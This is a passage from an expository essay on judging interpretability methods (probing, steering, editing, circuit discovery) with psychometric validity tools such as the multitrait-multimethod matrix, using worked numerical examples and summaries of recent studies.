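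It is less clear that these heads retrieve a surviving memory. All three kinds of context mention the old answer, and attention heads are good at copying names from earlier in a prompt. A useful control would put an unrelated name in the same context. If the model then gave that name, copying would be the better explanation. If it returned only to its original answer, the case for a surviving mechanism would be much stronger.

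Several observations can help to tell the two kinds of edit apart.

| Observation | If the edit altered the mechanism | If the edit overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the answer from the layers where the model looks up the fact | It finds the new answer or none | It still finds the old answer |
| The question appears in a new format or context | The new answer holds | The old answer can return |
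| Researchers retrain the model on half of the original facts and test the other half | Few of the untrained facts return | Many of them return |
| Researchers remove only what the edit added while the model runs | The old answer stays absent | The old answer returns |

Guo and colleagues made the first three of these observations on their sports facts. After edits at the places identified by output-based tracing, probes on the early layers still decoded the original sport almost perfectly, and retraining on half the athletes recovered as much as 63 percent of the lost accuracy on the other half. After edits at the lookup layers, the probes decoded the original sport much less accurately, and retraining recovered only about 20 percent.

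The probe evidence is the least independent of the three, since Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers. A probe can also find an old answer that the model no longer uses. Retraining, on the other hand, may teach the answers afresh if the facts follow a pattern. Guo and colleagues therefore left out the edits that changed every player of a sport to golf, since a model that relearns "basketball" for half the players could reasonably guess it for the rest. The agreement between probes, formats and retraining is more persuasive than any of them alone.

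All of these tests are indirect, because nobody knows where a model stores the facts it learns in ordinary training. Checking an edit against another localization method would only show whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset, et al., 2026) avoids this problem by planting facts in known weights. It trained language models with one and seven billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. It divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details well in the models' outputs but mostly failed to target the weights that held them, and the details could resurface under attack. When given the correct weights, even a simple gradient method erased the details thoroughly and resisted those attacks.

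So knowing the location can help a great deal when the goal is to remove information rather than merely suppress it. Planting, however, forces each fact into one known set of weights. A natural fact may have several copies, in which case there would be no single right place to edit. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers accurately identified a planted storage site, but knowing the site did not predict the better place to intervene. In its other comparisons, the best choice of weights varied with the training objective and the type of personal detail.

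The corresponding test for a truthfulness direction would start with a steering vector that makes a model treat false statements as true. Researchers could check whether the components that distinguish true from false statements without the vector still do so while it is active. If they do, the vector is overriding that distinction at a later stage, and its success reveals little about how the model draws the distinction.

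## The multitrait-multimethod matrix applied to interpretability methods

Suppose that probing and steering both identify a model's middle layers as where it handles truth. Their agreement is weak evidence if they would also identify those layers for sentiment or any other concept. To check, a researcher has to measure at least two concepts with at least two methods and compare all the scores. Psychologists do this with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) to present convergent and discriminant evidence in one table.

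Campbell and Fiske (1959) start from the premise that every test combines a trait with a method, and that separating the two requires more than one trait and more than one method.

### Campbell and Fiske's design

The smallest possible matrix has two traits and two methods. Campbell and Fiske discuss one that uses data from H. S. Conrad, whose subjects answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts.

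| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The table has four kinds of entry:

- The reliability diagonal, in brackets, holds each test's correlation with a repetition of itself (same trait, same method).
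- The validity diagonal holds the correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait, here 0.61 and 0.51.
- The same-method blocks hold correlations between different traits measured by one method, here 0.63 and 0.64.
- The remaining entries, 0.45 and 0.49, share neither trait nor method.

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. They ask four things of a matrix:

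1. The values on the validity diagonal should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of them should exceed the entries in its row and column that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with each other whichever methods measure them.

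The first requirement concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. Conrad's data meet the second, though only narrowly for electrical facts (0.51 against 0.49), and fail the third. They aren't enough to test the fourth, because it requires a pattern across several pairs of traits and two traits form only one pair.

Measures often fail the third requirement. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, not far below the reliabilities of the two ratings (0.82 and 0.80). The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In an animal experiment, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as each measure's reliability. The wheel presumably measured how much an animal likes to run. Someone who saw only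 that correlation might have based a theory of hunger and thirst on it.

### Two concepts, two methods and 32 layers

For a network, a researcher could apply two methods, probing and steering, to two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, at each of a model's 32 layers. The layers take the place of Conrad's subjects, and each gets four scores. Two are the AUROCs of a truth probe and a sentiment probe at that layer. The other two are how much steering at that layer changes the model's preference for true answers and the sentiment of its text. The construct is how much a layer contributes to the model's handling of a concept. If both methods measure it, the layers that score high for truth under probing should also score high for truth under steering, and truth scores should match sentiment scores less closely.

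The numbers below are an invented example.

| | Truth, probing | Sentiment, probing | Truth, steering | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, probing | (0.75) | | | |
| Sentiment, probing | 0.70 | (0.75) | | |
| Truth, steering | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.75) | |
| Sentiment, steering | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | (0.75) |

The correlation of 0.30 between probing and steering for the same concept is barely higher than the 0.25 between truth under one method and sentiment under the other, and far lower than the 0.70 between different concepts under the same method. A paper that reported only the 0.30 could describe it as modest convergence between the two methods.

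An additive model turns this comparison into shares of variance. It writes the score of a layer for concept $c$ under method $m$ as

$$X_{cm} = G + C_c + M_m + E_{cm}$$

where $G$ is common to all four scores, $C_c$ belongs to the concept, $M_m$ belongs to the method and $E_{cm}$ is whatever remains. Suppose that each score has a variance of 1, that the parts are independent of each other, and that each kind of part has the same variance in every score. The correlation between two scores is then the total variance of the parts they share:

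$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{neither in common:}\quad & \sigma_G^2 = 0.25\\
\text{same concept:}\quad & \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_C^2 = 0.30 \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma_C^2 = 0.05\\
\text{same method:}\quad & \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_M^2 = 0.70 \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma_M^2 = 0.45\\
\text{remainder:}\quad & \sigma_E^2 = 1 - 0.25 - 0.05 - 0.45 = 0.25
\end{aligned}
$$

Five sixths of the 0.30 correlation between truth probing and truth steering is therefore not specific to truth, because truth probing also has a correlation of 0.25 with sentiment steering. Correcting for unreliability doesn't help, because it divides every correlation by 0.75, raising 0.30 to 0.40, 0.25 to 0.33, and 0.70 to 0.93.

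Applying the same subtraction to Conrad's averages gives 0.47 for the general part, 0.165 for the format and 0.09 for the content. These are 61, 21 and 12 percent of the reliable variance. The other 6 percent belongs to particular combinations of content and format. Vernon, whom Campbell and Fiske cite, had estimated 61, 21½ and 11½ percent for the same three parts.

The additive assumption matters for such combinations. If steering worked well for sentiment at late layers but badly for truth there, the difference would be part of $E$, along with the noise. In the invented matrix, the reliability of 0.75 and the error of 0.25 add up to 1, so $E$ is all noise. If the reliability were 0.85, 0.10 of that 0.25 would be repeatable interaction between concept and method.

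The assumption of independence is harder to defend. If truth and sentiment tend to depend on the same layers, or if probing and steering share a flaw, the extra correlation is counted in $G$. The 0.05 is a minimum because it covers only what truth does not share with sentiment, and some of the general 0.25 might be valid information about truth. Campbell and Fiske made this point about Vernon's estimates, and concluded that a general factor cannot be interpreted until researchers add methods and traits that differ more.

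### How layer depth can imitate agreement

In a matrix over layers, an obvious candidate for the general part is depth. Suppose that all four scores correlate at 0.5 with a layer's position in the network, and that scores for different concepts under different methods have nothing else in common. They will then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the whole general part of the example. A partial correlation holds depth $D$ constant:

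$$r_{XY\cdot D} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XD}\,r_{YD}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{XD}^2)(1 - r_{YD}^2)}}$$

The 0.30 falls to 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07, and the 0.25 falls to zero. The 0.70 only falls to 0.60.

Depth could easily have effects of this size. In Hase and colleagues' editing experiment, the choice of layer explained most of the variation in success. Probes for many concepts do badly in the first layers, before the network has combined information from different words, and steering at the last layers leaves the network little chance to act on the change. Scores therefore probably rise and then fall with depth, so a control that assumes a straight line would miss part of the effect. Depth effects can also be mistaken for method variance. If probing scores climb and then stay high for every concept, while steering scores peak halfway for every concept, the probing scores for any two concepts will correlate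 strongly.

The middle layers may really contribute more to processing many concepts, so the effect of depth is not necessarily an artifact. But a claim about truth needs evidence beyond this general effect.

One remedy is to subtract each layer's average score before computing the correlations. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression prediction, made the same kind of correction to participants' scores for nine symptoms under each of five protocols. Before the correction, the average correlation was 0.738 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. Subtracting each participant's average lowered the same-symptom correlation only to 0.620, but lowered the different-symptom correlation to −0.069. Part of the different-symptom drop is arithmetic, because scores that must sum to zero for each participant can't all rise together.

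If only truth and sentiment are measured, subtracting a layer's average from its two scores under one method leaves exact opposites, so the scores correlate at −1 whatever the network does. A researcher who wants to remove the effect of depth this way should measure more concepts, perhaps a dozen. Another option is to compare attention heads within the same layer, which holds depth constant, but single heads have smaller effects, so their steering scores would probably be noisier.

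### Score format in AI benchmarks

Nobody seems to have published a complete matrix that crosses several concepts with both probing and steering. Sadeghi and Becker's sweep provides much of the data for one, covering truthfulness and sentiment under both methods at ten layers in each of three models, but they used it to compare directions. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) applies Campbell and Fiske's table within interpretability. Its traits are two qualities of an explanation, so the table tests ways of grading explanations, not whether different methods find the same mechanism.

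The largest related study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, concerns models' outputs. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark with a concept such as reasoning or bias. They excluded four benchmarks that barely distinguished between the models and four with formatting problems, then correlated the models' rankings on the remaining 48. The design is not fully crossed because the benchmarks' creators did not try to pair every concept with every format.

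For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers could compare the influence of concept and score format. They predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, free response with exact matching, or free response judged by a language model). The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model judged the responses, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

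The second result probably overstates the effect of format. Free-response refusal benchmarks use language models as judges, so a regression can't fully separate the effect of judging from the effect of refusal. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark helps separate the two. Its rankings grouped with those of other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than those of the free-response refusal benchmarks, as the format explanation predicts. Many editing tasks in interpretability, including the steering task of Wu and colleagues, also use a language model as judge, so steering scores for two unrelated concepts could correlate because the same judge graded both.

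The bias benchmarks come closer to Campbell and Fiske's design, since several of them measure both gender and racial bias. Models' rankings on gender and racial bias within one benchmark agreed better than their rankings on gender bias across benchmarks, which violates the third requirement. Accuracy on one bias benchmark, BBQ, also correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23). A typical BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss this because of prejudice or poor reasoning. The same test can also support a benchmark's label, as it does for OR-Bench, which measures excessive refusal. OR-Bench correlated much more strongly with other benchmarks of excessive refusal than with any of the three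 kinds of capability benchmark in the comparison.

General ability is the counterpart of layer depth here. Better models score higher on almost everything, and the analysis did not remove this effect. The effect may explain why rankings agreed about as well between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as within either group. The researchers suggest removing the first principal component, the dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation, but that would also remove any reasoning ability that rises with general ability.

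### Circuits found by different methods

The website Mechanistic Validity proposes a matrix for comparing $k$ circuits across $m$ discovery methods. Researchers run each method on each task, then fill a $km \times km$ table with either the Jaccard overlap between circuits or the correlation between the scores the methods give to components. Under the proposal, agreement should be highest between methods on the same circuit, lower between different circuits under one method, and lowest between different circuits under different methods.

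The first half of that order is Campbell and Fiske's third requirement. Researchers would be wrong to treat the second half as a condition of validity, because methods that contributed no variance of their own would make the last two values equal, which would be the best possible outcome. The proposal does not include a completed matrix.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, supply several entries in the matrix. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. Their two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, are closely related. Both approximate a component's effect from the change in its activity, but RelP replaces the usual gradient with another signal propagated backward from the output. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower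 than the average of 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

So the results fall far short of the third requirement, even though the methods are so similar. Each method was fairly consistent across examples, so noise is not a good explanation. Typically, 89 percent of the components in an example's circuit under EAP-IG, and 78 percent under RelP, recurred in at least half of the task's examples.

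Part of the explanation is that EAP-IG mostly selects MLP blocks, which made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of its circuits in two Gemma models. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, including only 26 MLP blocks, and Li and Subramani kept the top tenth of components (about 23) for each example. Circuits of roughly that size made almost entirely of MLP blocks are bound to overlap, whatever the task. Removing components also showed little task specificity in EAP-IG's circuits. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's, compared with 5.4 points for RelP.

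Circuits made of single MLP neurons discriminated between tasks better than circuits made of coarser units, but were less consistent. Removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's, but recurring neurons typically made up only about 4 percent of an example's circuit.

A full matrix would also compare the 0.23 with the overlap between one task's EAP-IG circuit and another task's RelP circuit. If that overlap were also around 0.2, none of the agreement between methods would be specific to the task. Chance is too low a baseline for this purpose, since two random sets that each held a tenth of the components would be expected to overlap by only about 0.05.

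The additive model does not apply to Jaccard overlaps, because they are not correlations and depend on circuit size. The methods' scores for individual components would be a better basis for the analysis. The scores from EAP-IG and RelP on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36.

Overlaps within a single task are not very high either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found overlaps of 0.37 to 0.79 between circuits from inputs in different frequency bands, and notes that running one method twice on the same data produces similar variation. Both studies measured overlap in connections between components, so their results are only loosely comparable to the 0.56 between different tasks, but that value falls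 within both ranges.

Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons why two methods fail to agree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) provides evidence for a version of the third. With each of several discovery methods, it found several good circuits for the same task, with small and variable overlap. If a network has many subnetworks that can each do a task, two sound methods may find different ones. Low agreement would then count against the assumption that the task has a single circuit more than against the methods.

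### Steering responses across sixteen traits

Testing the fourth requirement, a stable pattern among the traits, requires many concepts. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) used answers from 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires, whose 16 subscales cover traits such as loneliness, extraversion and satisfaction with life. They asked whether the relations among these traits inside language models resemble the relations among the students.

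The steering test measured how the answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct changed on all 16 subscales when a direction fitted for one subscale was added to the model's hidden states. Repeating this for each subscale produced a 16 × 16 table, with the steered traits as rows and the measured traits as columns.

Hsu and colleagues subtracted the average of each row and each column because some steering directions change the answers to every question, and the answers to some questions change whichever direction is used. This removes much of what would otherwise be general or method variance. The remaining pattern correlated with the students' pattern at 0.28 (p = 0.009). In a second run, which used nine directions derived from contrasting high and low answers, the correlation was 0.14 (p = 0.216). They call the steering experiments exploratory, and the results varied with the choice of layer.

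On the same model, the similarities between contrastive directions matched the students' pattern at 0.37, and the correlations between scores predicted by probes matched it at 0.83. These figures are higher than the 0.28 for steering but not comparable with it, because Hsu and colleagues removed row and column averages only for steering. The probes also had an advantage, because they were trained to predict the same subscale scores whose correlations were used to test them.

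The methods also give conflicting results about which models have the structure. The contrastive directions showed almost no human-like pattern in models of up to three billion parameters, yet steering effects were most trait-specific in two models with three billion parameters. Either the methods measure different things or the directions in small models are too unreliable to compare, a possibility Hsu and colleagues cite as a reason for caution. A multitrait-multimethod analysis would correlate the methods' patterns with each other, not only with the students'.

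### Shared data and shared assumptions

Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods in a matrix to be as independent as possible. In one of their examples, observers rated people's popularity and expansiveness in a single session, and the ratings correlated at 0.84. The correlation was 0.32 when the people themselves gave information on the two traits through separate tasks.

Probing and steering are rarely independent in this way, and the harm depends on what they share. If a shared factor affects all the scores equally and adds 0.10 to every correlation between methods, the example's 0.30 and 0.25 become 0.40 and 0.35. The gap is still 0.05, so the evidence about the concept remains.

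Sharing a *dataset* is worse. Truth probing and truth steering would use the same texts, but truth probing and sentiment steering would not, so a flaw in the truth texts, such as true sentences being more familiar, would raise only the correlation between the two truth scores. If flaws in the truth and sentiment texts each added 0.10 to the correlation for their own concept, the concept's share would appear to triple from 0.05 to 0.15, and the error could not be detected from the matrix. The simplest precaution is to build the probe from one dataset and the steering vector from another with a different source and format.

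Researchers also have to decide what counts as one method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) studied whether multilingual models work internally in English. Probes that classify hidden states detected the structure of the different languages earlier in the network and showed less bias toward English than probes that decode hidden states into words. A matrix that grouped both under "probing" would hide this disagreement. But the decoding result might be more relevant to a researcher interested in how English-like a model's predictions become. Campbell and Fiske allowed for this, noting that a response habit one tester wants to exclude can be the trait another wants to measure. If reading a concept and changing it are different roles inside a network, as Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest, some of the variance that the example assigns to method is real information about the network.

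### Too few cases and unstable models

The example's 32 layers are also too few to estimate the correlations precisely. A correlation of 0.30 over 32 independent cases has a 95 percent interval from about −0.05 to 0.59, and neighboring layers are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The comparison that matters is 0.30 against 0.25, and 32 layers cannot reliably distinguish the two because each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.17, more than three times the difference. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had the same problem with 25 language models as its cases. Correlations of up to 0.53 between two personality instruments were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the researchers concluded that they could infer almost nothing about single entries in their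 matrix.

The number of concepts also matters for the statistics. Psychologists often replace the simple subtraction with a structural-equation model, which estimates separately how strongly each score depends on its concept and on its method. A matrix of two concepts and two methods provides 10 variances and covariances. The standard version of the model has 14 unknowns (eight dependences, four error variances, one correlation between the concepts and one between the methods), so the data can't determine them all. With three concepts and three methods, there are 45 variances and covariances for 33 unknowns.

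Even then the model often fails. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists problems that include estimates that never converge and negative error variances, which are impossible. These problems occur even with data simulated to fit the model. Simplified versions are more stable, but they either rule out correlations between methods or drop one of the method factors, and experts disagree on which version to use.

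Marsh and colleagues propose returning to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, but with correlations corrected for random measurement error. Researchers measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, preferably three or more, and fit an ordinary measurement model to estimate these correlations. They then test the differences between the average correlations of the blocks, using standard errors that account for the whole model. Such a measurement model rarely fails to converge.

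They applied this to 18,047 students in four countries, using five traits, such as self-concept and achievement, in each of five school subjects, which took the place of methods. Correlations averaged 0.43 for the same trait across subjects, 0.39 for different traits within a subject, and 0.15 for different traits in different subjects. Subtraction gives shares of 0.15 for the general part, 0.28 for traits, 0.24 for subjects and 0.33 for the rest. Because the model had already removed measurement error for most of the traits, they interpreted the remaining 0.33 mainly as interaction between trait and subject, which the usual structural-equation models assume is absent. The gap between 0.43 and 0.39 had a standard error of about 0.005, so it was clearly real, even though it was slightly smaller than the gap in the invented example.

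For a network, the indicators could be three separate sets of prompts for each combination of concept and method. Finding enough cases is harder, because Marsh and colleagues recommend more than 200 and few language models have that many layers. Attention heads would work better as cases, since a model such as Alpaca-7B has 1,024 of them, though heads in the same layer are not fully independent. Better estimates would make the gap between 0.30 and 0.25 easier to measure, but they would not remove the effect of depth or of a flawed dataset that both methods share.

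## Whether psychometric validity theory suits neural networks

Researchers who use a multitrait-multimethod matrix assume that they can judge a score by its correlations with other scores. Psychologists disagree about this assumption. Some hold that validity concerns the conclusions people draw from a score, while others hold that correlations cannot establish validity unless the attribute in question causes the scores. The disagreement matters more for neural networks, because researchers can change the supposed cause inside a network, which psychologists can rarely do with a trait.

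### Three accounts of a valid test

In Cronbach and Meehl's relational account, a test measures a construct if its scores behave as the nomological network predicts. They had traits such as latent hostility in mind and thought it unlikely that a test's construct would be physiological. They considered claims that identify a construct with something in neuroanatomy or biochemistry a minor class of construct-validity claims. In interpretability, almost all claims are of the equivalent kind, identifying a construct with something inside the neural network.

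Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. On this view, a truth probe is neither valid nor invalid in itself. The interpretation "a high score means that the model represents this sentence as true" may have good support, while the decision "the scores stayed high, so we can release the model" has very little. No single kind of evidence is required, as long as the evidence as a whole makes a compelling argument.

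Michael Kane later turned this into a procedure. An investigator writes out every inference between the test responses and the final interpretation or use, along with the assumptions behind each. The investigator then checks whether the chain of inferences is complete and the assumptions are plausible, with more ambitious claims needing more support.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject this emphasis on interpretation. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Validity is then a property of the test, whether or not anyone has evidence for it. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores instead of looking for validity in the attribute's relations with other attributes.

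Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh explain in *Validity and Truth* why correlation is too weak a basis for validity. Under one standard definition, a test measures an attribute if its expected score rises with that attribute. But scores rise with many attributes, so by this definition every test measures an indefinite number of them, and if any correlation is enough, all tests are valid. Latent variable models also require that, once the attribute is fixed, the score depends systematically on nothing else.

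Klein's restaurant-review score that adds half a point for good food also rises with good service, so it measures both by the loose definition. By the strict definition it does not measure service, because it still varies with the food among reviews that praise the service equally. Borsboom and colleagues concede, to their surprise, that neither logic nor evidence determines which definition to use.

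### From capabilities to mechanisms

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben defends Cronbach and Meehl's account for testing what language models can do. The causal account needs an internal attribute to refer to, but a capability such as reasoning may be only a pattern in a model's behavior. Interpretability research could in principle find such an attribute, but Freiesleben judges that it has mainly found mechanisms for narrow matters such as addition or facts about Paris. Messick and Kane's account avoids the question of whether the attribute exists, but it gives little help in working out what "reasoning" means, and Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

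Freiesleben's procedure therefore starts with the nomological network. A researcher might borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning comprises narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and build a benchmark for each task. Across many models, reasoning scores should then correlate with working-memory scores and hardly at all with emotional-intelligence scores. If they don't, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. Starting from a theory of human abilities keeps terms such as "reasoning" close to their ordinary meaning, though the theory may not fit language models. The approach is also practical, because it is much easier to give dozens of tests to a model than to a person.

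Part of this case also applies to mechanisms. A researcher who finds a direction that changes a model's answers still has to determine what the direction represents, because the intervention does not show this. It might encode truth or caution. To decide, she needs to know how each relates to other things she can measure.

The worry about existence is much weaker for neural networks, however. A direction or an attention head certainly exists, and researchers can set it to any value. The concept they have named it after may not exist, but Borsboom's causal condition lets them test this by experiment. To find out whether truth causes a probe's score, a researcher can change whether a sentence is true while keeping its wording, as in the stories about Anna's key, and see whether the score changes. The condition does not require the attribute to affect the model's behavior, so a probe can validly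 measure something that the model never uses.

The same reasoning applies to scoring a method, where the attribute is how well the method captures the mechanism. If that attribute causes the score, destroying the mechanism should lower the score. Heap and colleagues tested this with randomized networks, and the autoencoder scores failed the test in the largest model.

Messick suggested that directly probing the processes behind people's responses, most simply by asking them to think aloud while they worked, might provide the most illuminating evidence. Interpretability researchers can record every activation, so they are much better off here than the psychologists who wrote the theory. Hood's *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (2009) compares Messick's and Borsboom's accounts, and Freiesleben cites it for the proposal that the two complement each other. The proposal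 seems right for mechanisms. The nomological network gives "truthfulness direction" its meaning, and many of its links are causal, so researchers can test them by intervening, much as work on induction heads already does.

### Choosing what to correlate

Psychometric correlations usually describe differences between people. A positive correlation between two tests means that people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Interpretability research has no obvious equivalent of the person taking the test. Researchers may compute correlations across models, layers, features or inputs, and the choice can reverse the result.

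In the following invented example, researchers measure truth detection (AUROC) and the share of answers that steering changes, at three layers in each of three models.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.64, 15% | 0.68, 10% | 0.72, 5% | 0.68, 10% |
| Medium | 0.76, 30% | 0.80, 25% | 0.84, 20% | 0.80, 25% |
| Large | 0.88, 45% | 0.92, 40% | 0.96, 35% | 0.92, 40% |

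Across the three models' averages, detection and steering correlate at +1. Across the layers of any one model, they correlate at −1. Across all nine cells, the correlation is 0.8, which follows from

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \eta_X\,\eta_Y\, r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

where $\eta^2$ is the share of a score's variance that lies between models. Here it is 0.9 for both scores, so the pooled correlation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1).

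Both patterns are plausible. Larger models might represent truth more clearly, which would help both detection and steering. Within a model, a late layer might encode a judgment that is easy to read, but a change made there would have few later layers left to affect. A researcher who relied on the 0.8 and steered at the layer with the best probe would choose the worst of the three layers for steering in every model. People show the same kind of reversal. Skilled typists are faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

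In Hase and colleagues' editing experiment, the tracing and editing results agree when averaged over facts but hardly agree from one fact to the next.

Validity theory can still apply to neural networks, since Messick extends "scores" to attributes of groups, situations and objects. But the unit of analysis has to match the claim. Testing whether good detection methods are also good steering methods requires comparing methods, while testing whether a probe detects when the model states a falsehood requires comparing inputs. A claim about a mechanism usually concerns one network, so the evidence has to come from variation within that network. The correlations across models that Freiesleben recommends for capabilities can't establish such a claim. Variation within a network is easy to obtain, because a researcher can run the same model on 10,000 sentences with no memory carried over from one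 to the next, which a psychologist can't do with a person.

Independent cases are harder to find. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses studies that save money by using the data points in a single training run as separate experimental units. Such studies suffer from interference, in which treating one unit affects another. Layers have the same problem, because steering at layer 10 changes the input to layer 11. Researchers can reduce this interference by intervening on one layer per run. They should also compute the correlation separately within each of several models, which would have exposed the reversal in the example.

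### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Convergent validity assumes that different measures have a common target. Before their work on unstable circuits, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by counting explanations. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

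They followed the two usual strategies. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They counted a circuit as perfect if it still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed, and an interpretation as valid if it assigned each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neuron's activity. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

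In the other strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables when the neurons' activity is replaced with activity from another input. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and tested two. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to neurons. Across both strategies, the network had 45,702 explanations that met the field's criteria, most of them incompatible with each other.

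The same neuron can be interpreted in different ways depending on the cutoff for counting it as "on." Suppose its activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. It is an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.3 and an AND gate if the cutoff is 0.7. Each such choice multiplies the total number of interpretations. The example also suggests that this total exaggerates the disagreement between them, since both labels simplify the same graded response.

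When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. But training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to do many things with the same parts. A network with two binary inputs has only four possible input combinations (apart from some added noise), so its behavior rules out very few explanations.

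Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. They take this as a sign that the problem persists in larger networks, but the layers they searched were again three neurons wide. Other researchers have found several good circuits for the same task in language models, which is better evidence that the problem persists at scale.

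Psychologists know a version of this problem from factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many tests by a few underlying factors. If $\Lambda$ holds the strength of each test's dependence on each factor and $\Psi$ holds the leftover variances, the predicted covariances are

$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Lambda^{T} + \Psi = (\Lambda R)(\Lambda R)^{T} + \Psi$$

for any rotation $R$. The data therefore can't determine whether the factors are, say, verbal and spatial ability or two mixtures of them. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about autoencoders. If the encoder remixes its features and the decoder undoes the remixing, the reconstruction is exactly as good, but a "speech" feature and a "music" feature may have become two blends of speech and music. Requiring sparsity narrows the options without guaranteeing a single answer.

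Psychologists still measure abilities despite this problem. They can add assumptions that select a rotation, or claim only what every rotation has in common. Interpretability researchers can likewise treat what all the surviving explanations share as established. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of indistinguishable explanations an equivalence class, and stress that it depends on the experiments available. For example, a magnetized iron filing and an unmagnetized one look and weigh the same, but someone with a magnet can tell them apart.

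A further experiment would probably distinguish between many of the XOR explanations. If two circuits use different neurons, they may lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher silences one neuron in the full network. Convergent validity would then depend on whether methods lead to the same predictions, and low overlap between two circuits would count against them only if their predictions also differed. The drawback of this reply is that a researcher who accepts it can no longer speak of *the* circuit.

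Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. For people who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, such as having to justify leaving out each component that the explanation omits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments.

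### Whether useful results are enough

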